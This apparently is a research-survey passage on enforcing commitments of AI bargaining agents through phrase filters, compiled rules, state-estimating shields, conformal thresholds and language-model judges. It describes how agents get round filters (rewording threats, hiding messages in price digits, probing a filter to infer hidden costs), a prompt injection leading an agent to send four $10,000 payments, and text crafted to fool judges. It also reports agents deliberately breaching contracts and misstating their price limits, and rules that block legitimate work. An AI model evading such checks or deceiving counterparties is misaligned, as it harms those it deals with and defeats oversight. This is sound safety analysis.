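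The phrase list is easy to read and takes little compute to run, but it misses some threats and blocks some harmless messages. Adding phrases catches more threats but also blocks more harmless messages. The list can never catch every threat, because a threat can be worded in endless ways, and the agent can also misspell a phrase or switch languages.

The error message that helped Hong and colleagues' agents would make matters worse here. When a spending cap blocks a payment of 45, the agent can try again with 40, which complies. But the easiest way to get a threat past a phrase list is to make the same threat in other words. Even an agent with no bad intent is likely to keep whichever wording gets through if its training rewards good prices and threats bring them.

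The ban on free text misses far fewer threats, because the agent has no field in which to write one. The agent can still exert pressure through the pattern of its offers, as the last row shows, though whether that counts as a threat or as ordinary hard bargaining is debatable. It could also hide a message in the digits of its prices if the other side knew the code. The rule covers only the channels that pass through the filter, so the buyer's staff could still make a threat by phone.

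The filter also blocks every harmless message, and some of those messages create value. Suppose the parts are worth 120 to the buyer and cost the seller 50 to deliver in one batch, so the gains from trade are 70. If delivering in two batches would cost the seller only 35, and the wait would lower the parts' value to the buyer to 115, the gains would be 80. Both sides could be better off, but neither can propose two batches using only a price and a quantity.

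The firm could add a field for the delivery schedule, which would recover the extra 10. It could also add fields for payment terms, warranties and spare parts, but these would cover only the possibilities that its designers thought of in advance. One advantage of negotiating in words is that either side can raise something nobody had planned for.

A seller might also doubt the buyer's motives for proposing such a rule. In Liang and Xu's experiments, restricting agents to numbers raised the buyer's average share for at least one model, so a buyer who offers, as a courtesy, to give up free text may also benefit from doing so.

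Between these extremes, the firm could let its agent choose from a menu of fixed sentences with blanks for numbers. Fixed text is one of the simple methods on Hong and colleagues' list. The menu could include "Could you deliver in __ batches?" and leave out anything about other customers. "We have another offer at __" is a harder case because one supplier may read it as information and another as a threat, and the designer has to decide whether to include it before knowing who will read it. The firm could instead add a language model to an otherwise ordinary rule to answer a narrow question about each message, but then the filter would rely on a judge again.

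### Translating prose into rules

Most firms already have their policies in prose, and rewriting them as rules by hand is slow. Several research groups now use language models to do this. The model runs once, before the agent starts, and ordinary code then enforces the rules it produced.

Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, give the example of a policy that requires a car assistant to close any window open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. The translated rule specifies a tool for reading the window positions, a threshold of 20 and the action to take for each window above that threshold. If the windows are at 25, 100, 0 and 10 and the assistant proposes to turn on the air conditioning, the checker returns the proposal with two missing actions, closing the first window and closing the second. A buyer's firm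 could use the same form for a rule that its agent must withdraw its standing offers to other suppliers before accepting one supplier's offer.

The same system had trouble with ambiguous requests. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can check whether the assistant asked the driver a question and got a "yes", but not whether the assistant should have asked.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often translation goes wrong. Their compiler works in four steps:

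1. Ordinary code splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It has to choose each condition from a fixed vocabulary that people have written for the domain, and it repeats the exercise five times.
3. Ordinary code tests whether each proposed rule can work at all, and repairs or rejects those that can't. It then keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced.
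4. The compiler outputs the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The third step repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline policy and 13% for a retail policy. In one case, a clause requiring the agent to authenticate the customer first had become a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that do the authenticating, so no customer could ever have been authenticated. When Yu and colleagues switched off all these tests on a separate set of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

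A rule can also run without errors but have the wrong meaning. Yu and colleagues looked for such rules by replaying recorded conversations and checking which rules would have blocked actions in successful ones. One telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. In the replay, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

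The final rules for airline and retail reduced violations, which Yu and colleagues measured with separate rules they had written by hand. Among actions that changed a customer's records, the share in violation fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. Task success rose on the airline tasks, though the gain was statistically significant only on measures that required repeated success. Task success in retail did not change significantly.

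Restrictive rules interfered much more with legitimate work in a benchmark of attacks on agents that use the workplace chat program Slack. Yu and colleagues compiled rules that blocked messages and other changes whose target the user had not named. No attack succeeded, but task success without an attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because many legitimate tasks required the agent to find the right person or channel by reading. A rule that a buyer's agent may pay only suppliers named by the firm would have a similar effect on an agent whose job is to find new suppliers.

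### Why nobody can check the translation directly

A correct translation would give the same verdict as the prose in every possible situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes this as the natural standard and explains why nobody can check it directly. Unlike a program, prose gives a definite verdict only after somebody has interpreted it, and natural language is ambiguous at every level. Any automatic procedure for deciding whether the program and the prose agree is therefore uncertain.

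Researchers have to compare the code with something else. Yu and colleagues describe how three other systems do so:

- FORGE translates a policy into a logic language called Datalog. Its developers review the result by hand and also check whether the rules cover and follow from the original clauses.
- VeriGuard writes policy code and proves that each function meets a formal specification.
- Zwerdling and colleagues' system keeps rewriting its code until the code passes tests based on examples of compliance and violation, which a language model supplies.

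A proof is stronger than a set of tests, but the specification also depends on someone's reading of the policy, and the proof cannot correct a misreading.

The airline policy, for example, forbids changes to the flights on basic economy tickets but allows customers to change their cabin. The translated rule blocked both, and Yu and colleagues identified four requests to change cabin that it had wrongly refused. The people who wrote the handwritten rules had made the same mistake, so those rules would also have blocked all 228 airline actions that the translated rules blocked in a replay. Comparing the two sets of rules therefore could not have revealed the error.

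Ambiguity in a rule can also change the measured rate of violations. The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change. Agents without a filter broke this policy in 66.3% of their changes if each change needs its own "yes", but in 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together. A buyer and seller could likewise disagree over whether a manager's approval covers one payment or a whole order.

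Yu and colleagues also asked a strong language model to judge 160 of these actions, 60 of which the handwritten rules had marked as violations. When the model was shown only the policy clauses that those rules were meant to cover, its verdicts matched theirs about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements, 43 were differences of interpretation, 30 came from factual errors by the model, 3 came from gaps in the rules, and 1 was unresolved. More accurate models should make fewer factual errors, but where the policy can reasonably be read two ways, no single verdict is correct.

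The bargaining parties can agree that the translated rules, rather than the prose, are the commitment, which an automatic checker cannot do. The seller then only has to read about ten rules and decide whether it is content with them. It doesn't have to trust the translator or settle what the original policy meant.

The firm also has to read the code behind each condition. One of Yu and colleagues' conditions is called "action requested by user", but for most actions its code looks for verbs such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages. In one test, the rule refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" was not among its verbs. In another, it allowed the agent to create a calendar event that a hidden instruction had called for, because the user had asked for something else, an email.

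### Contracts that a program can read perfectly

Two agents negotiating a new contract can write it in terms a program can process. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested this with a simulation called ContractSim. In its main setting, one language model buys meals from another over eleven weeks. They negotiate in ordinary English, and a third model then converts the agreement into prices, quantities, payment dates and a few optional clauses.

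Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. Sajja and Zimmermann checked the conversions by hand and found all 159 accurate.

They had made the task manageable by restricting what a contract could contain. The prompts told both agents to state every price, delivery and payment explicitly. The converter recognized four kinds of optional clause:

- The supplier may substitute one dish for another.
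- The customer may deduct the value of missing meals from a later payment.
- The supplier may make up a shortfall in the next delivery.
- A party may stop performing once the other has broken the contract.

The converter ignored any other remedy, and it would also have left out a clause against threats or a promise of good faith. The perfect score therefore shows that current models can reliably turn clear commercial terms into data, which is useful for commitments like clause A, but it is not evidence about clauses C and D.

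An accurate record of a contract did not make the agents keep it. In a separate experiment, Sajja and Zimmermann gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a partner that complied for as long as they did. The agents broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the last payment once all the meals had arrived. Contracts that were easier to fulfil did not lead to fewer breaches. According to an analysis of the agents' reasoning, which relied partly on a language model, 93.6% of the customers' breaches were deliberate.

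The prompts in that experiment told agents only to maximize their own gain. When Sajja and Zimmermann added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the agents that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Those agents also earned less. A counterparty usually cannot see the other agent's prompt. Even the lower rates would worry a supplier that delivers first and gets its last payment afterwards.

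A filter could have prevented the missed payments in the simulation. The customer has to name an amount in each payment week, so the filter could block any amount below the contracted one, just as a Diplomacy contract can leave a unit only one legal move. Outside the simulation, the customer could send nothing, so the supplier would need an escrow account, which could be set up with the amounts and dates in the accurate record.

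### What the rule leaves out

The case for proxy rules is strongest when both sides can inspect them before signing. The seller can look for loopholes, ask for changes or charge more for the remaining risks. If it finds that a rule against threats doesn't cover telephone calls, it can decide whether that matters. It has no comparable way to inspect how a neural network classifies threats.

Once the parties have signed, however, the filter enforces only the rule. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, the aim was to pay only people the user wanted to pay, and the policy approximated this by allowing payments to anyone the user had named or already paid. The filter stopped every payment to the attackers' own account. But in a task where the user had only asked a question, hidden instructions led one agent to send four payments of $10,000 each to somebody the user had paid before, which the rule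 allowed.

The agent in that test was following an attacker's instructions. A bargaining agent has its own reason to look for such cases, because its job is to get the best deal the filter allows. If the filter blocks threatening language, the agent may discover that suddenly cutting its offer frightens a weak supplier just as well. The supplier could insist on another rule, such as one that forbids the buyer from ever lowering a standing offer. A filter can enforce that rule exactly, but the rule would also stop the buyer from lowering its offer after learning that the parts are defective. The supplier also has to think of the rule before it signs.

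## Checking outcomes and hidden facts with state estimators

Clause B commits the buyer to never accepting less than 40% of the gains from trade. A fixed price cap can only approximate this rule, because the highest price the rule permits depends on the seller's cost. If the parts are now worth 100 to the buyer and cost the seller *c*, the highest permitted price is 60 + 0.4*c*, or 80 when *c* is 50. A filter can apply this formula in one line of code, but it needs a value for *c*, which offers don't include.

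Some outcomes are easy to check because the filter's owner knows the relevant fact. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 bargaining over an item that was worth 41.4 to the buyer and cost the seller 35. The buyer agreed to pay 55, and a safeguard blocked the trade. A safeguard needs only the buyer's value to detect that the buyer would lose money. It would also need the seller's cost to enforce clause B, which sets the highest permitted price at 38.84 in this case.

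A *state estimator* is a component, often a neural network, that infers hidden facts from observations. Most of the evidence on how well filters work with estimators comes from research on robots and vehicles.

### Computing the safe actions from a model

A *shield* is an action filter whose rules a program computes from a formal requirement and a model of the agent's environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to learned agents.

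One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but 6 litres may flow in before the agent can close it again. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

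The program finds such limits by treating the problem as a game. An opponent chooses the flow of water, within the range the model allows, and the agent chooses the valve setting. The program finds every state from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the opponent does. The shield then allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. For the tank, the game had 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

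Planning ahead matters in bargaining too. Suppose the buyer must keep its total payments within 100 and pay every balance it owes. It should not pay a deposit of 40 on an order that leaves a balance of 70, because the two payments would total 110. A running sum would allow the deposit, since 40 is within the cap, but a shield would block it.

The shield's guarantee, like the spending cap's, doesn't depend on the neural network, but it does depend on the model of the tank. If water can enter it at 3 litres a second, the guarantee no longer holds. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment.

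Their shields also received accurate information about the current state. In an experiment with the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield got its inputs, such as the oxygen level, directly from the game simulator. A bargaining filter cannot read the seller's cost directly in this way.

### When several states look alike

An environment is *partially observable* if observations do not fully determine its state. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, gives each simulated counterparty a hidden price limit, degree of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent has to infer these from prices and messages. This is difficult because an aggressive seller with low costs may open at the same price as a conciliatory one with high costs.

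Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields for environments that the agent can only partly observe. Their estimator keeps a list of all the states still possible given the history. Updating the list requires information about which changes of state can happen, but not how likely they are. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state on the list.

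Suppose the buyer's filter knows only that the seller's cost is between 40 and 60. It must allow for a cost of 40, so the limit is 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. Like any stronger restatement, this limit causes false blocks. If the cost is actually 50, the filter blocks permitted prices between 76 and 80.

Such lists can also become hard to compute, because their potential size grows exponentially with the number of observations that several states share (*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, 2025). This is a minor problem for clause B, where the only hidden fact is one number. A more serious problem is that a possible cost of 40 lowers the limit to 76 even if its probability is one in a thousand.

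### Estimates with a chosen error rate

An estimator can leave out unlikely states if its users know how often it will leave out the true one. *Conformal prediction* is a standard way to control how often that happens. Suppose the firm has records of 99 past deals in which it later learned the seller's true cost. It runs the estimator on each deal and sorts the errors by size. If it wants its ranges to contain the true cost 90% of the time, it takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 10, the firm extends each new estimate by 10 in both directions, so an estimate of 50 becomes a range from 40 to 60.

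The range contains the true cost with at least 90% probability even if the estimator is poor, but a poor estimator produces wide ranges. This mainly requires the new deal to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same process.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used this method to build a shield. The estimator returns a set of states, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. They tested it on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's position and heading from camera images, choosing among 15 possible states.

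Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot fail less often but get *stuck* more often, meaning that no action was safe in every state in the set. At 95%, the robot could complete more runs than with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's single best guess, but at the higher settings it completed fewer.

The conformal guarantee covers the estimate but not the actions that the shield allows. Scarbro and colleagues hope to guarantee in future work that each allowed action is safe with the chosen probability. This is difficult because the calibration data come from an agent without the shield, and a shielded agent encounters a different mix of situations. They suggest collecting new data with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating the process. A buyer's firm would have the same problem, because the filter changes which deals the firm makes.

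### Tracking probabilities over time

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, instead use the whole history. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information.) From labelled examples, they calculate an interval for how often each true state produces each observation. After each new observation, the shield uses these intervals to update the range of probabilities for each state. It allows an action only if, throughout that range, the action is safe with at least a chosen probability β.

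Their worked example has two states and fits a seller whose cost is either 50 or 40. Clause B permits a price of 80 only if the cost is 50. Suppose the chance of that is between 40% and 60%, and the seller then refuses an offer of 75. Sellers with a cost of 50 refuse such an offer 70% to 90% of the time, and sellers with a cost of 40 refuse it 20% to 40% of the time. In the worst case, the chance that the cost is 50 is now

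(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 54%.

It is 87% in the best case and 73% with the middle value of every range. If β is 60%, the shield blocks a price of 80, but a filter using the middle values would allow it.

The intervals contain the true error rates with a chosen level of confidence. If they do, the agent is guaranteed to stay safe for *H* steps with a probability of at least (βγ)^*H*, where γ is the minimum chance that the system stays safe for one more step after an action that is acceptable in its true state.

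In the experiments γ was 1, so with β at 0.95 the lower bound on the chance of avoiding failure over 20 steps was 0.95^20, or about 36%. In the taxiing task, the agent avoided failure in 66% of runs at that setting. A buyer accepts only one price per deal, so the bound for a single deal would be 95%, but the chance of complying in all of 20 deals could be as low as 36%.

The table compares the interval shield with a simpler version that treats the measured error rates as exact. It shows each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures.

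| Task and shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, exact rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing, intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Avoiding obstacles, exact rates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Avoiding obstacles, intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Scarbro and Mangal attribute the differences between tasks mainly to how much each observation reveals about the state. In the obstacle task, 50 states produce only three different observations. In a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the observations almost identify the state, and every shield could complete at least 97% of runs without getting stuck. A method that ignores probabilities, like Carr and colleagues', blocked nearly all taxiing runs from the first step.

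They also compared their interval shield with the conformal one, using the perception data from the earlier taxiing study. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in only 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%, completing 2%. The interval shield failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and completed 22%.

An aircraft that gets stuck may be able to stop and call for a human operator, but a buyer whose filter blocks every price the seller would accept gets no deal. A few rounds of offers probably reveal less about a seller's cost than a camera reveals about a taxiway, so a strict filter for clause B could block many good deals.

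### When the counterparty supplies the data

The filter could ask the seller for its cost, which the seller knows best, but the answer may be wrong. If the seller reports a cost of 60 when the true cost is 50, the price limit rises from 80 to 84. A buyer who pays 84 keeps 16 of the 50 in gains, or 32%, which breaks clause B even though the filter applied its formula correctly.

The rule is still one line long, but the hard part is now making the estimate. Relying on an estimate also weakens the commitment as a bargaining tool. The seller gains nothing by arguing with a fixed limit, but if the limit depends on the seller's reported cost, each extra 10 the seller claims can raise the price by up to 4.

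The buyer has the opposite incentive. If it enters its own value as 90 instead of 100, the limit at a cost of 50 drops from 80 to 74. The buyer can also choose an estimator that tends to guess low, and the seller may be unable to detect this even if it can examine the estimator.

Language models already misstate their price limits when bargaining. *Used Car Salesbots?* scored honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both price limits, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on average. In another setting, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. A buyer's agent can ignore such a claim, but a formula that uses the reported cost automatically gives the seller a higher limit.

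An estimator could ignore the seller's claims and use only its offers. Liang and Xu found that opening offers can be informative. When buyers moved first, those with private reasons to want large orders asked for 77.8 units on average, and the others asked for 41.6. But the buyers who wanted large orders also had a reason to hide their type, since a seller who recognized it could demand more. In their reasoning, they showed an intention to pass as the other type at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, compared with 1.3% for the other buyers. An estimator trained on offers that nobody had a reason to disguise would become less accurate once its use gave negotiators a reason to disguise their offers.

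### Whether the guarantees survive

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways conditions can change after the shield's designers collect their data. If the agent starts to visit different states, the intervals remain valid because they describe the observations each state produces, not how often the state occurs. If the states start to produce observations at different rates, the guarantee holds only while those rates stay within the intervals.

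Bargaining involves the second kind of change. The seller decides how often to claim 60 when its cost is 50, and it can switch from "rarely" to "always" as soon as it learns about the filter, whereas a camera's errors do not depend on what the shield does with the images. Scarbro and Mangal did test their shields against unfavourable error rates, but only ones within the intervals.

Conformal guarantees have a similar weakness. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated language models' answers to 90% coverage before the models saw other agents' answers. When the other agents unanimously gave a wrong answer, coverage fell to 73.9%. The buyer's estimator would have a similar problem if all its information came from a seller telling a consistent false story.

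Recalibrating on new data helps in some cases. Suppose sellers exaggerate their costs by 10, and the filter learns to subtract 10 from every claim. The sellers respond by adding half of what the filter subtracts to their original 10, so they now exaggerate by 15. The filter then subtracts 15, they exaggerate by 17.5, and the exaggeration eventually settles at 20. If the sellers add 0.9 of what the filter subtracts, it settles at 100. If they add all of it, the exaggeration grows by 10 with every recalibration and never settles.

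Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove general results about this kind of feedback. Their number *L* measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the predictor, like the 0.5 and 0.9 in the example. If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both correct coverage and informative ranges in every such environment, however much data it has. If *L* is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data required grow in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)², so a guarantee takes about 4 times as much data at 0.5, and 100 times as much at 0.9, as it does when *L* is 0.

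They also ran a test on credit-scoring data with simulated manipulation. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction, calibrated on the old data, fell well below its 90% target. When they retrained the predictor repeatedly and then calibrated it on fresh data, coverage stayed close to 90%, but the ranges were wider. For clause B, a wider range lowers the limit. For example, if the range for the seller's cost grows from 40–60 to 30–70, the limit falls from 76 to 72.

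In their account, *L* is large when manipulation is easy. A seller can effortlessly type "our cost is 60", so a guarantee that relies on such claims is unlikely to hold. It is more likely to hold if it relies on evidence the seller can't easily fake, such as published prices for raw materials. Even then, the firm needs to learn the true costs in at least some deals to calibrate its estimates.

### Predicting an outcome

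The seller's cost is already a fact when the buyer makes its offer, but other commitments concern what will happen afterwards, such as "never make an offer that ends the talks" or "never agree to a price that will put the supplier out of business". An estimate of the present is not enough to check these. Carr and colleagues found that agents with a state estimator but no shield still acted unsafely, and note that estimators "only reason about history and not about the future".

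The filter would therefore need a model of how other people and firms respond. For the water tank, two ranges of flow were enough. If a model of the seller allows for every response, any offer might end the talks, so the shield blocks every offer. If the model assumes the seller accepts any price above its cost, the shield allows offers that a real seller might reject out of pride, or because the seller's own filter forbids accepting them.

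Standard game theory does not reliably predict these responses. It predicts that a side that knows both price limits will take most of the gains when the other side knows only its own. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, when the seller knew both limits, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the gains on average, depending on the language model.

Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee assumes an exact model of how the state changes from step to step. This is reasonable for clause B, since the seller's cost is unlikely to change during a short negotiation, but much less reasonable for a commitment about whether a supplier will survive the year. The firm could replace that commitment with "never pay less than the supplier's current cost", which concerns a present fact, but a supplier can go bankrupt for many reasons other than being paid below cost.

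### Making the hidden fact visible

The firm may be able to avoid estimation if an auditor whom both sides trust signs a statement of the seller's cost. The filter then checks the signature and applies the formula, so it is again a few lines of code that anyone can read. If there is no statement, the filter uses the cautious limit of 76.

This default gives sellers a reason to disclose their costs. A seller with a cost of 60 can raise the limit to 84 by getting an audit, and one with a cost of 50 can raise it to 80. Only a seller with a cost of 40 gains nothing, so the buyer can infer that a seller without a statement probably has a low cost. Economists call this process *unraveling*. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) note in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that it can fail, for example when disclosure is expensive or when the other side can't tell whether a player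 is able to disclose.

Escrow could serve the same purpose when the audit takes time. The buyer pays 84 into an escrow account, and if the audit finds a cost of 50, the buyer gets 4 back and the seller gets 80. Before the deal, the filter only has to check that the contract contains this arrangement.

Disclosure can also reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war. One could avoid the war by letting inspectors see that its army is strong, but it refuses because the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point. Similarly, a seller may not want to reveal that its cost is 50. Clause B limits how little the buyer may accept but not how much it may take, so a buyer who learns the cost may offer 51.

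DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is for the seller's program to reveal the cost only if the buyer's program has committed to a suitable response, such as never offering less than 70, which would leave the seller 40% of the gains. They prove that, with commitments of this kind, agents can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium. Without verified disclosure, they can't always do so, because agents may gain by lying about their private information.

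The filter could also receive the audited cost without passing it to the buyer's agent. But the agent could work out the cost by trial and error, because if the filter blocks 81 and allows 80, the cost must be about 50. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a secure box in which copies of the agents inspect each other's commitments. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out information that another agent, under its commitment, refused to disclose. In 2023, they wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems were as transparent as their framework requires.

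An ordinary audit can be done with existing technology, but it requires judgment. For example, the auditor must decide how much of the factory's rent to count towards these parts. Two honest auditors might arrive at costs of 48 and 53, which give limits of 79.2 and 81.2. The parties can avoid a dispute by agreeing in advance on the auditor and the accounting method. The filter can then enforce the resulting limit exactly.

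## Checking meaning with learned classifiers and language models

Nobody can certify the meaning of every message in a negotiation the way an auditor can certify a seller's cost, so the buyer's filter has to rely on a judge to enforce clause C, the ban on threats. Firms can already buy filters of this kind. Google Cloud lets a company write rules for its agents in plain English, and a language model checks each proposed tool call against the rules and the conversation before the call runs. One of the sample rules forbids automatic refunds above $75. Ordinary code can enforce that rule exactly, so using a judge for it only adds cost and a chance of error.

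### One sentence, three meanings

Suppose the buyer's agent might send any of these messages:

- "If you don't ship by Friday, you'll lose business. The port closes on Saturday for two weeks."
- "If you don't ship by Friday, you'll lose business. We'll tell your other customers that you deliver late."
- "If you don't ship by Friday, you'll lose business. Another supplier can deliver on Monday."

The port message is a warning, because the harm would come whatever the buyer did. The message about other customers is a threat, because the buyer itself would cause the harm and would gain nothing from it except pressure on the seller. The last message states the buyer's outside option, meaning the best it can do without a deal. Buying elsewhere would hurt the seller, but the buyer would do it for its own benefit.

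All three messages begin with the same sentence. If the agent sent only that sentence, its meaning would depend on facts outside the text, such as whether another supplier exists. So one message can break clause C while an identical message does not, just as two identical offers of 90 can differ in whether they break clause B.

Researchers who label threats have to distinguish them from neutral warnings. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of language models negotiated over a shared pool of resources. If their combined requests exceeded the pool, both got nothing. The rubric for "threatening language" excludes a neutral warning about this rule unless the speaker uses it to coerce. "If you take that much wood, we both get nothing" could therefore be labelled a warning or a threat, depending on the speaker's purpose.

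A threat can also be absent from the words. In a sample story from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a man phones a new mayor and offers "a good deal" on a city contract. The mayor is frightened because he knows the man is unscrupulous and could pay an investigator to dig up dirt on him. A judge that received only the man's opening words would classify them as an ordinary business proposal.

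### Whether judges use the context

Ray tested how well judges use context when the wording cannot help them. The test presented 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, in two versions each. The call, its arguments and the instruction behind it were byte-for-byte identical in both versions. In one version the instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which had no such authority.

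A good judge gives the unauthorized version a higher risk score. Ray counted each pair as 1 if the judge did so, ½ if the scores tied and 0 otherwise, and took the average. A judge that receives only the action must give both versions the same score, so its average is exactly 0.5 by design.

With the context included, the results depended heavily on the model:

- A model with 0.5 billion parameters tied on all 123 pairs, so it stayed at 0.5.
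- A model with 3 billion parameters was right on 15 pairs and tied on 108, which gives (15 + 54) / 123 = 0.561.
- A model with 7 billion parameters was right on 116, tied on 6 and was wrong on 1, which gives (116 + 3) / 123 = 0.967.

So a judge needs to see the relevant fact, but can still get the answer wrong when it does. The 7-billion-parameter result is also close to the best case for bargaining, because the deciding fact was a clear label and the right answer followed from a stipulated rule that only the user has authority. To recognize a threat, a judge may have to work out whether the buyer really would be better off with another supplier. The conversation may not reveal this, and the buyer's agent has a reason to exaggerate how good the alternative is.

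### Why fewer misses mean more false blocks

Most judges return a score, and the filter blocks any message that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also blocks more harmless messages. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a judge has only three possible ratings:

| Judge's rating | Share of threats | Share of harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60% | 5% |
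| Medium risk | 30% | 15% |
| Low risk | 10% | 80% |

A filter that blocks only the high rating misses 40% of threats and blocks 5% of harmless messages. If it blocks the medium rating too, it misses 10% and blocks 20%. Blocking a random share of the medium-rated messages gives rates in between. If the filter blocks half of them, for example, it misses 25% of threats and blocks 12.5% of harmless messages. Plotting all these pairs of rates gives the judge's *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic).

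No other rule based on these ratings can do better. Blocking the high rating catches 12 percentage points of threats for each point of harmless messages it blocks. The medium rating catches 2 points, and the low rating an eighth of a point. The best rule therefore blocks the high rating first, then the medium, then the low. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, which Ray applies to filters. A wrapper around the judge still blocks some share of each rating, so the curve already covers it. To get below the curve, the filter needs new information, such as the earlier messages or a score from a different model.

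The limit depends on the information used. A better model could get more from the same messages than the curve for one judge's ratings allows, but the messages themselves also have a curve, which limits every model given only those messages. If the sentence about losing business is sometimes a threat and sometimes not, even a perfect reader of English who receives only that sentence will make mistakes.

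Researchers often summarize an ROC curve by the area under it (*AUC*), which is the chance that the judge scores a random violation higher than a random permitted action, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing judges, but it is a poor guide to buying one because it doesn't determine the false-block rate at the miss rate a firm can accept. Ray found three judges with AUCs of about 0.81 whose curves differed visibly in the region that matters most for a filter.

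### Setting the threshold

A firm can choose the threshold with the conformal method described earlier for estimates of the seller's cost. Suppose it has 99 messages that people have identified as threats and wants to miss at most 10% of new threats. It uses the 10th lowest of the judge's scores for those messages as the threshold. If new threats resemble the old ones, the next threat's score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. Ten of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

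The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Some of the most accurate safety classifiers give unreliable confidence scores, according to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), and wrong answers given with over 90% confidence are especially dangerous. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) explains that the conformal guarantee still holds when scores are overconfident, because overconfidence only makes the threshold more extreme. The paper studied a gate that decides which cases a simpler model may handle. Correcting the gate's confidence cut its calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06, but changed the share of cases sent to the simpler model by at most 2.5 percentage points. How well the score ranked the cases mattered much more.

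The same method can limit false blocks instead if the firm calibrates on harmless examples. *ConformalGuard* (2026) did this with a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. The false-block rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of real violations caught fell by 6.3 percentage points. The paper advises repeating the calibration after any change to the model or its prompt.

A strict target requires many known violations. With *n* of them, the method takes the score whose rank is the target times (*n* + 1), rounded down. For a target of 5%, that rank is below 1 unless *n* is at least 19. With fewer examples, the method can only certify a rule that blocks everything.

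The chance of a miss also grows over a negotiation. If a judge misses each threat with probability β, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *H* threats gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^*H*. With β at 10%, an agent that threatens in each of 20 messages has an 88% chance of getting at least one threat through. If each message has only a 5% chance of being a threat, that chance falls to 9.5%. The independence assumption favors the judge, because an agent that has found a wording that works can use it again.

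The cautious way to keep the risk for a whole negotiation at 10% is to divide that risk by the number of messages. For 20 messages, this gives a miss rate of 0.5% per message, which takes at least 199 known threats to calibrate. Ray also proves that a firm can avoid this division by treating each past negotiation as a single example and using its lowest-scoring threat. The firm then needs records of whole negotiations that resemble future ones.

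None of these guarantees covers text written to mislead the judge. Such text substantially raised the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges that Ray tested on it.

### Twenty-three judges

In the main comparison, Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 short instructions from AgentDojo. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals an attacker wanted the agent to carry out. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better.

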